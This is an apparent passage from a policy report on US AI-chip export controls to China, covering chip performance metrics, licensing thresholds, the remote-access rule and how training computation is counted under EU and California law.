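The halt lasted about three months. In July 2025 the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025). Despite that title, Nvidia still needed licences, which officials were now willing to grant.

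IFP also wanted a permanent rule and suggested two versions. One would control any data-centre chip packaged with HBM that would itself need a licence if sold separately. The other would make memory bandwidth a control parameter alongside TPP and performance density. The first is simpler but very imprecise, since it would probably cover even the V100, which has HBM2, and would miss the L20, which uses GDDR. A bandwidth threshold would treat both kinds of memory alike, and BIS could adjust it over time.

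### The January 2026 ceilings

BIS did adopt a bandwidth threshold in January 2026, but for a different purpose. An application to export a chip from the United States to China or Macau can receive case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 GB/s. Applications for chips that reach either ceiling still face a presumption of denial.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines total DRAM bandwidth as the combined rate between the chip and all its DRAM, both HBM in the package and GDDR outside it. Bandwidth to memory that the chip reaches over a link to other devices can count as interconnect bandwidth instead, but any DRAM traffic that the exporter leaves out of the interconnect figure must go into the memory figure.

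| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Below both ceilings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,830 | 4,800 GB/s | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 GB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia B30A, estimated | about 28,000 | about 4,000 GB/s | No, TPP is too high |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 8,000 GB/s | No, both are too high |

The MI325X performs 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which puts its TPP within 0.4 per cent of the 21,000 ceiling. BIS names the MI325X and the H200 as examples of eligible chips, and probably chose that ceiling so that the MI325X would qualify.

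In 2025, Nvidia was reported to be developing the B30A, a chip for China with one of the B300's two dies. The estimates in the table are half the B300's figures. The chip's TPP would be about 18,000 at 8 or 16 bits, which is below the ceiling, but 28,000 at 4 bits. The highest value counts, so the chip would exceed the ceiling. Nvidia could bring it under by cutting its 4-bit speed by slightly more than a quarter, without slowing the longer formats that developers prefer for training.

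A chip made only for China would still not qualify, however. BIS limits the policy to chips that were commercially available in the United States when it published the rule, and it ties export volume to American sales.

The rule changed only how officials review applications, so the H200 and MI325X remain in 3A090.a and each export still needs a licence. The more lenient review standard does not apply to shipments to China from a third country or to Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Applicants also have to describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Customers who rent computing power from the buyer may not pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not cover, unless BIS agrees.

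An H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of an H20 but only 1.2 times the memory bandwidth. The roofline model implies that it generates tokens in small batches only 20 per cent faster. The gain is far larger in training and in reading prompts, which the H20 does badly. Allowing H200 sales was therefore a bigger concession on developing models than on running them.

### H20 and H200 sales by December 2026

Approvals came well before deliveries. As of late February 2026, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). In July, another official, Jeffrey Kessler, said that only a very small quantity had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

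By then China's government was the main obstacle. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the government let in the first H200s for ByteDance and Tencent in August under its own case-by-case import licences, but required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

In November, a House committee released records showing that BIS had approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and says the number delivered was unclear. Officials granted the approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). An analyst who counted all the approved chips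 as installed in Chinese data centres would greatly overestimate China's computing power.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had left them out of its forecast. The Hopper generation includes the H20 and the H200, and CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* (2026) confirms that the halt covers the H200. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story.

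Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne also cites earlier Reuters reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that many H200s would cost $15 billion, and $2.4 billion would buy only about 96,000. Nvidia may have recorded the rest in another period or not yet counted them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

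The US terms add to the cost of the H200. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, but the review policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to go there first and incur a 25 per cent tariff.

Congress may soon replace part of this policy with a law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders in both chambers have agreed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after Hopper, for at least 18 months. The B30A belongs to that generation, so a slower 4-bit mode would no longer help it qualify for sale there. H200 sales could continue under licence, but Congress would have 30 days to block each one.

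## Adding up chips, clusters and remote access

The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong have about the same combined processing speed as four million H20s, so analysts learn little from the number of chips alone. Adding up the chips' TPP gives a single figure for any mixture. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used such totals to set quotas, cap exports and decide when a foreign data centre needs a licence to serve Chinese companies.

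### From one chip to a total

The calculation takes two steps:

Total TPP = number of chips × TPP per chip, added up over every type of chip

H100-equivalents = total TPP ÷ 15,830

A company with 1,000 A100s and 500 B300s has 4,992,000 + 28,000,000 = 32,992,000 TPP, or about 2,084 H100-equivalents. The B300s are a third of the chips but account for 85 per cent of the total TPP.

Not all analysts convert this way. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) count a B200 or B300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents. This is close to the B300's advantage over the H100 at 8 or 16 bits but well below the ratio of their TPPs, which is 3.54. By Epoch's conversion, the company's 500 B300s are worth 1,250 H100s instead of 1,769. Multiplying a published number of H100-equivalents by the H100's TPP of 15,830 can therefore give the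 wrong TPP for checking a legal threshold, especially for the newest chips.

### Equal totals, unequal clusters

Each of these clusters has about 15.83 million TPP, or 1,000 H100-equivalents:

| Cluster | Peak speed at 16 bits (petaFLOP/s) | Combined memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 989 | 3,350 |
| 6,685 H20s | 989 | 26,740 |
| 283 B300s | 637 | 2,264 |

The H20 cluster has eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100 cluster, so it can generate far more text when users have long conversations and batches stay small. The H100 cluster is better for training because it needs 125 eight-chip servers instead of 836, so far less traffic crosses the slower network between servers. It also uses less electricity. At Nvidia's ratings of 700 watts per H100 and 400 watts per H20, the chips alone draw 0.7 megawatts in the H100 cluster and 2.7 megawatts in the H20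 cluster.

The B300 cluster has the same TPP as the H100 cluster only because of its 4-bit speed. A developer training at 16 bits would get about a third less computing performance from it than from the H100s.

About 3,170 A100s also add up to 15.83 million TPP, but the A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode. A developer who trains mostly in that format, as DeepSeek did, would have to use 16 bits on the A100s, at half the H100s' 8-bit peak speed. About 3,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards reach the same total but have no NVLink.

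A total also counts every chip at its peak performance. If two clusters have the same peak, but one achieves 40 per cent of it on a training run and the other achieves 20 per cent, the second takes twice as long to finish the same run. Chips that are broken, without power or still in a warehouse also count in full unless the analyst removes them.

### The supercomputer definition

The 2022 end-use control on supercomputers in China sets the oldest of the current totals, and it doesn't use TPP. The definition that IFP quotes sets a limit of 100 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits or 200 petaFLOP/s at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. The control covers many chips too weak to fall under 3A090, which is why it could apply to the H20.

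Developers now do most AI training at 16 or 8 bits, and neither format counts. The 64-bit limit is almost irrelevant to some AI chips. For example, reaching 100 petaFLOP/s at that precision would take 125,000 H800 cards.

IFP suspected that DeepSeek's V3 cluster and Tencent's H20s both breached the 32-bit limit. Using ordinary 32-bit speeds instead of TF32 speeds weakens the case against Tencent without settling it, but for DeepSeek the choice determines whether the cluster exceeds the limit. An H800 performs about 67 trillion operations per second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so DeepSeek's 2,048 chips reach 137 petaFLOP/s, well under the limit. In TF32 each chip performs about 495 trillion, and the total is five times the limit. The definition refers to "single-precision (32-bit)" speed, which normally means the ordinary format, so the case against DeepSeek looks weak unless those chips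 belonged to a larger system.

The volume condition also applies. IFP estimated that a cluster of about 2,700 H20s would fill 85 racks and take up about 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles, which is well within the volume limit. The roughly 4,500 H20s needed at ordinary 32-bit speed would take up about 25,400 cubic feet in the same layout.

IFP measured height only to the top of the racks, 7 feet. If the envelope extends to the ceiling, the larger cluster would be too spread out to qualify in a room more than about 11.5 feet high. IFP acknowledges that the definition doesn't specify how much floor space to include or whether to count cooling equipment. A company could in principle avoid the control by spacing out its racks, though this would require more cabling and reduce efficiency.

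"Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can know that a customer is building a supercomputer without being certain of it. An exporter that sees warning signs has a duty to ask questions. IFP considered an order large enough for hundreds of supercomputers to be such a sign.

### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips by TPP in much of the world. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQ, each licence would have used up part of the host country's allocation. A company could have applied to become a "national validated end user", which would have given it its own allocation in that country. Its later purchases would no longer have counted against the country's allocation. Chips for "universal" validated end users would not have counted against country allocations either.

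A smaller buyer could use a licence exception with a yearly limit on TPP. According to a summary on JD Supra, a legal news site, sellers using the exception had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP or more, which is about 200 H100s or 57 B300s.

Setting quotas in TPP rather than in number of chips prevents buyers from getting more processing speed by switching to a newer model. It also gives them a reason to choose chips with high memory bandwidth relative to their TPP, such as the H200, which uses no more of a quota than an H100. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody learned how buyers would have responded.

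### The 50 per cent cap on H200 exports

Under the January 2026 rule on H200-class chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews an application case by case only if the applicant shows that the total TPP exported to China and Macau will be no more than 50 per cent of the TPP shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Both totals cover the same product, so if every unit has the same specifications, TPP cancels out and the cap allows one chip for China or Macau for every two shipped to American customers.

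The American total covers the period from the product's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application. It therefore grows as long as the product sells, and it never falls, even when American owners retire their chips. If a company has shipped a million units in the United States by January and ships 200,000 more by July, its cap rises from 500,000 to 600,000.

*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that the cap would allow about 890,000 chips. That total includes both the H200 and AMD's MI325X, so describing it as 890,000 H200s is inaccurate. The estimate assumes that American customers bought a little under two million of the two chips combined in 2025. If they bought 1.5 million, the cap would be 750,000.

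The estimate is probably too low because it counts one year's sales, and the H200 began shipping in 2024. It is also a ceiling and doesn't predict sales. BIS had approved almost that many Nvidia and AMD chips by November, but far fewer had reached mainland China.

IAPS also calculates that 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 per cent over its projected level for 2026. This implies a baseline of no more than about 360,000 H200s. Epoch's data give a much larger baseline. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and at their rate of 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips alone equal about 690,000 H100s. IAPS may have counted only the chips China would add in 2026, or it may have used lower estimates of Huawei's output. The 250 per cent figure is hard to use without knowing what the baseline includes.

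### The remote-access threshold

Before November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent American chips that it could not import. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 advisory opinion in which BIS decided that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated that view in 2014.

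The new rule narrows this freedom by controlling the supply of chips to data centres, but only those that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. It does not declare that renting out a computer is an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

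"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. The table shows the largest number of each chip that stays within the limit.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Most chips within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,830 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 214 |

Three racks of 72 B300s each would be just over the limit. The choice of chip also affects what a customer can do within the limit. The peak 16-bit speed of 758 H100s is about 56 per cent higher than that of 214 B300s. Someone who wanted to train a model without triggering the licence requirement would therefore do better to rent the older H100s.

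The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule covers computing power at a level that can train or run advanced models. DeepSeek's V3 cluster offers a rough check. Its 2,048 H800s have 32.4 million TPP, 2.7 times the threshold of 12 million. According to IFP, the training run took less than two months, so 758 of the same chips, which would stay under the threshold, could have done it in a little over five months at the same efficiency. The threshold would have delayed that run but not prevented it. It is more of an obstacle to today's largest training runs and to a company that wants to serve a very large number of users.

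The control covers processors in 3A090, the computers that contain them and related items. The H20 is outside 3A090, so a data centre outside China could offer Chinese customers any number of H20s without triggering this requirement. It is less clear whether the H20s count towards the 12,000,000 when an operator has both H20s and H100s.

Several provisions make the control hard to avoid by restructuring a sale. Morrison Foerster note that it applies to whoever holds the chips when their use changes, even someone who had no part in the original export. Sellers also cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. Data centres that were already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence if they want to keep serving those customers. BIS is taking comments until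 19 January.

A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the world's computing capacity grows. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. If that continues, 12,000,000 TPP will represent less than a third of its present share of world capacity by November 2027, and BIS would have to raise the threshold to about 40 million TPP to keep the share constant. If BIS left the threshold unchanged, it would cover many more ordinary cloud contracts.

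### Measuring a customer's share

The total TPP of a building full of chips is easy to calculate, but it is much harder to determine how much of that total a particular customer has.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 4,000 H100s, and a Chinese company rents 1,600 of them for eight hours every night. The whole data centre has 63.3 million TPP. The rented chips have 25.3 million, which is over the threshold, but averaged over the day this falls to 8.4 million, which is under it. The data centre's total seems the wrong figure to use, because Morrison Foerster describe a threshold on the access that these customers receive. Of the other two, 25.3 million is the safer choice, because TPP measures peak speed and averaging would let a customer rent an enormous cluster for a few hours at a time without exceeding the threshold.

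The total also depends on whether customers are counted together. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers both to "an entity" and to "companies" headquartered in the listed countries. If ten Chinese companies rent 100 H100s each, each has 1.6 million TPP and together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would add them up, especially since the rule covers indirect access and a single buyer could otherwise rent through several resellers.

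The preamble's phrase "to or for" also seems to cover a contractor in a third country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

Computing use is hardest to measure for customers who never rent a chip. A Chinese company might pay for answers from a model that someone else runs on chips serving hundreds of customers at once. The operator could assign the company a share of the chips' TPP based on the tokens it buys. If Chinese companies bought a quarter of the output of those 4,000 H100s, their share would be 15.8 million TPP. But this is an average, and they might use far more at busy times. The exemption for commercial recommender systems also complicates the count, because the same chips could run a shopping site's recommendations by day and train a language model at night.

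Spreading customers over several sites may not avoid the need for a licence. BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Many cloud companies run their sites roughly this way. A provider with 300 H100s for Chinese customers in each of three cities has 4.7 million TPP at each site and 14.2 million in total, so it would need a licence if the sites are linked. The total counts chips in different cities the same as chips in one room. This is reasonable for running models, which each site can do separately, but it overstates what the chips can do in a single training run.

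Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves these customers from the rest. The firm also regards the threshold and the aggregation method as key subjects for public comment.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

When a site's operator publishes no chip inventory, analysts have to estimate the number of chips before they can multiply it by a per-chip figure. Cottier and Bye did this for Huawei's data centre campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China.

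They started with satellite images. One of the campus's three zones had too little cooling equipment for modern AI servers, so they left it out. In the other two, they found four buildings with dense cooling. They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that the four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment. Three of the four showed signs of use, such as vapour above a cooling tower or blurred fan blades, but the fourth showed none.

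Satellite images do not show which chips are inside the buildings, so Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that the three working buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They converted these to 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. As a check, they calculated that Horinger would have used about 11 per cent of all the 910Cs Huawei sold, which they considered plausible.

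The 286-megawatt figure includes the idle building, but the count of 81,000 H100-equivalents does not, so dividing one by the other would make the site look less efficient than it is.

The conversion rate for the 910C is also uncertain. IFP cited reports that the chip had about 60 per cent of the H100's performance when running models, while Cottier and Bye took a figure of 76 per cent from Huawei's disclosures. At 60 per cent, Horinger's 910Cs would be equivalent to 63,000 H100s instead of about 80,000.

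Cottier and Bye estimate that SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has a capacity of roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 14 times Horinger's. The confidence interval for Horinger alone puts the ratio between 8 and about 31, a large gap even at the low end. The ratio also depends on Epoch's choice of conversion. If Colossus 2 contained only B300s, using TPP instead would raise the ratio to about 20.

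Site estimates go out of date quickly. IAPS calculated that Colossus 2 had the computing power of 280,000 H200s in March 2026, about a quarter of Epoch's figure for November. The two groups may have measured the site differently, but much of the increase probably came from new chips. An analyst who compared a November estimate for Horinger with the March estimate for Colossus 2 would find that Colossus 2 had about 3.5 times as much computing power, instead of the 14 times found using November estimates for both.

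## Counting the computation used to train and run models

TPP and the data-centre totals built from it are rates. The main laws on AI models instead use the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union and 10²⁶ in California. Developers seldom publish their models' totals, but outsiders can estimate them from the size of the model and its training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran.

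Even specialists on compute thresholds sometimes confuse rates with totals. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the thresholds as often measured in operations per second, which is a rate, but the examples it lists, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, are totals.

### Estimating from the model

Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each of a language model's weights, also called parameters. In training, the chips then work backwards through the model. They calculate how the error depends on each layer's inputs, so that they can continue to the layer before, and how it depends on each parameter, so that they can adjust it. Each of these calculations takes another 2 FLOP per parameter, for a total of 6:

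Training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

"Active" matters because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 671 billion parameters, but each token passes through only 37 billion of them. An analyst who used the larger number would get 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly put the model over the EU threshold.

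The formula also leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. That work depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports about 250 billion FLOP per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, compared with 222 billion from the formula. The difference is mostly attention, and it grows in proportion to sequence length. At about 32,000 tokens, it would equal the rest of the computation, so the formula would give only half the true count. DeepSeek used sequences that long only in a short later stage of training, so the error for V3 is small.

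Recalculating all the intermediate results during training to save memory would raise the computation from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to 8. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the standard factor of 6, so its count covers the computation the model required but leaves out any recalculation the chips performed. If a model is trained on the same text twice, the text's tokens count twice.

### Estimating from the chips

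The other estimate starts from the hardware:

Training FLOP = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission, puts it at 20 to 60 per cent for training language models.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million H800 hours, or 9.59 billion chip-seconds, for pre-training, the main stage of training. At the H800's 16-bit peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second, the chips could have completed 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The parameter formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 34.6 per cent. Measured against the peak for 8-bit arithmetic, which DeepSeek mostly used, utilisation was 17.3 per cent.

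The treatment of attention changes the answer too:

| What the count includes | FLOP per token | Total FLOP | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × active parameters | 222 billion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 34.6% | 17.3% |
| Attention to earlier tokens as well | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 39.0% | 19.5% |
| Attention to all tokens | 280 billion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 43.7% | 21.8% |

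DeepSeek published both of the higher 16-bit percentages, apart from rounding differences. The last row includes comparisons with later tokens, which the model cannot use and efficient software mostly skips, so the middle row better describes the computation performed.

All six percentages describe the same run, but an analyst who combines a utilisation figure with the wrong peak will misestimate the computation. An analyst who knew only the chip hours and assumed 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak would get 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the right answer. Using 40 per cent of the 8-bit peak instead would give 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Raising the assumed utilisation to 60 per cent of the 8-bit peak, the top of the usual range, would give 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3 would appear to exceed the EU threshold.

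Utilisation also varies a lot between developers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 per cent of the B300's dense 16-bit peak during steady pre-training, and 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. Assuming DeepSeek's 39 per cent for that run would roughly double the estimate of the computation it used.

Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean. Comparing the estimates is less useful as a check if the developer supplies the utilisation figure, because developers usually calculate utilisation by applying a formula like the one above to the number of tokens they process per second. Multiplying that figure by the chip hours then reproduces the first estimate. A regulator would need activity logs from the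 chips to make an independent check.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek-V3's well-known training cost of $5.576 million comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training, the later stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took 5,000.

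The figure therefore estimates the cost of renting the chips to train the final version of one model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which engineers change or remove one part of a system to measure its effect. For example, DeepSeek tested 8-bit training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it on V3. The figure also excludes salaries and data. Buying 2,048 H800s at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost about $61 million, excluding servers and networking.

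Even the number of GPU hours has been misreported. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), which tests AI research tools, includes a statement that DeepSeek used "2,788M" hours, a thousand times too many. The error probably comes from DeepSeek's own table, which lists "2788K". Dividing by the number of chips would have exposed it, because 2.788 billion hours is about 155 years of work for 2,048 H800s. An AI model was used to check the statement, and its check caught the error but wrongly described the $5.6 million figure as a community estimate that wasn't in DeepSeek's paper. The final verdict in *DeepResearchEval* still counts the model's answer as correct.

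### Whether the figure showed that controls had failed

The $5.6 million figure is weak evidence that US chip controls had failed, though many commentators took it as proof in early 2025. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until 23 October 2023, when the US government applied the revised controls to them ahead of schedule. The training run shows what a skilled team could do with chips that the first rule allowed, but it provides little evidence about the revised controls.

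Training DeepSeek-V3 took about as much computation as would be expected for its design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to the model and predicted 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the real figures. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 11 times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Much of the difference arose because DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, while Llama 3.1 405B uses all of them.

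The controls may also have kept DeepSeek's cluster small. Its network design could support up to 16,384 chips, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says the company deployed only about 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". With eight times as many chips and the same efficiency, DeepSeek could have used 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same 54 days of pre-training.

The commentators were right that chip controls failed if the aim was to prevent Chinese companies from training any competitive model. Training one took only 2,048 slowed-down chips, and more efficient methods keep lowering the number required. Chip controls are better at limiting a country's total computation, which determines how many experiments and large training runs its companies can carry out and how many users they can serve.

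### The legal thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What counts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Cumulative computation used for training | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run and later modifications | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Training computation | Revoked |

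The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under Recital 111, an introductory passage of the Act, the computation counted includes that used for activities and methods intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment.

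The European Commission (2025) added an annex on training compute to its July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models. The guidelines also use training compute to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that the Commission thought it impractical to list every capability that such a model must have.

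The guidelines set a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes it as an indicative criterion under which a company becomes a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a modification of DeepSeek-V3, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a company modifies a systemic-risk model and cannot estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a company could use as much computation as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3 and still be just about within the limit.

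California counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would cross the 10²⁶ threshold after another 3 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. A California State Assembly analysis shows that the state's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, combined the 10²⁶ threshold with a cost of more than $100 million and had a separate threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning a model it already covered. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier-AI laws too, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

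Executive Order 14110 is no longer US policy, though some articles still treat it as current. It required developers to report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations in total. It had a separate threshold for computing clusters, set at a rate of 10²⁰ operations per second.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* overstates the gap between existing models and California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations when it says that no current model meets the threshold because it is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, was already within a factor of three of the threshold. By December 2026, the figure associated with leading models was around 10²⁷, ten times the threshold.

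### What belongs in the total

A large AI project uses much more computation than its final training run does. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, or that creates training material specific to that model in its current state. They would leave out work that a developer could reuse for other models.

| Computation | Included under this proposal? |
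|---|---|
| Failed or abandoned runs | No |
| Reusable synthetic data (training text written by AI) | No |
| Distillation from a teacher model that scores possible outputs during training | Yes for running the teacher, no for training it |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts | Yes, including making the attempts |
| Later fine-tuning | Yes |

Synthetic data is the least settled of these. Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the methods that improve capabilities, which suggests that it should count in the EU. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that auditors would struggle to find synthetic text in a dataset or identify the model that wrote it. For distillation, they count the computation used to run the large model if the small model learns from its detailed scores, but not if the small model learns from ordinary text that the large model wrote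 earlier, because that text is synthetic data.

Which computation is counted can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on its final pre-training run, 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10²⁴ on synthetic data and 4 × 10²⁴ on abandoned runs. Under the proposal, only the first two count, so the total is 9 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Including the synthetic data raises the total to 1.05 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold. Including the abandoned runs as well brings it to 1.45 × 10²⁵, the computation used by the whole project.

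Excluding failed runs makes sense if the count is used to predict what the finished model can do, since those runs contribute only what developers learned from them. Analysts evaluating chip controls usually want to know what resources a project used, so they have less reason to exclude failed runs.

The computation used for reinforcement learning is easy to undercount because the model has to produce answers before it can learn from them. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter. If a model writes four answers of equal length and the developer trains it only on the best one, each training token takes about 8 FLOP per active parameter to produce, including the discarded answers, and about 6 to learn from. Applying the standard formula to the training tokens alone would count only 6 of those 14 FLOP.

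AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme case. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it took about 10¹¹, so almost all the computation went into playing. The corresponding share for language models is much smaller, but it is growing. The study estimates that one stage of fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B took about 1 per cent as much computation as pre-training, while post-training accounted for about 20 per cent of the total for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

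To reduce paperwork, the same study would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total. An omission of that size matters near a threshold. A developer that reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after leaving out 19 per cent of the total would have used about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross a threshold of 10²⁵.

### Computation after training

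Running a model takes about a third as much computation per token as training it. DeepSeek-V3 takes about 74 billion FLOP per token to run, and processing 44 trillion tokens for users takes as much computation as pre-training the model did. A popular service can process that many tokens quickly. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the legal thresholds on training and found that none imposes any duty based on the computation used to run a model afterward.

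Spending more computation on each task, rather than just serving more users, can make a model more capable because it can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Training thresholds then separate strong systems from weak ones less well. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much computation per task. *Beyond Training* suggests a smaller gap, with a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matching one trained with 10²⁶ when it uses much more computation after training.

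Both examples are illustrations, not measurements, and computation used to run a model can substitute for training computation only to a limited extent. Ord notes that a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more computation, because performance levels off until researchers find better ways to use it. The extra computation is also expensive for every task, whereas a developer pays for training once. A weaker model run with much more computation might therefore match a stronger one on a few valuable problems, but not for millions of users.

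One fix Ord suggests is a two-part threshold. It would cover any model pre-trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10²⁴, whose post-training lets it benefit from heavy computation during use. Regulators would need a test for that second condition. Because developers now train many models to reason at length, the condition could cover most models above 10²⁴.

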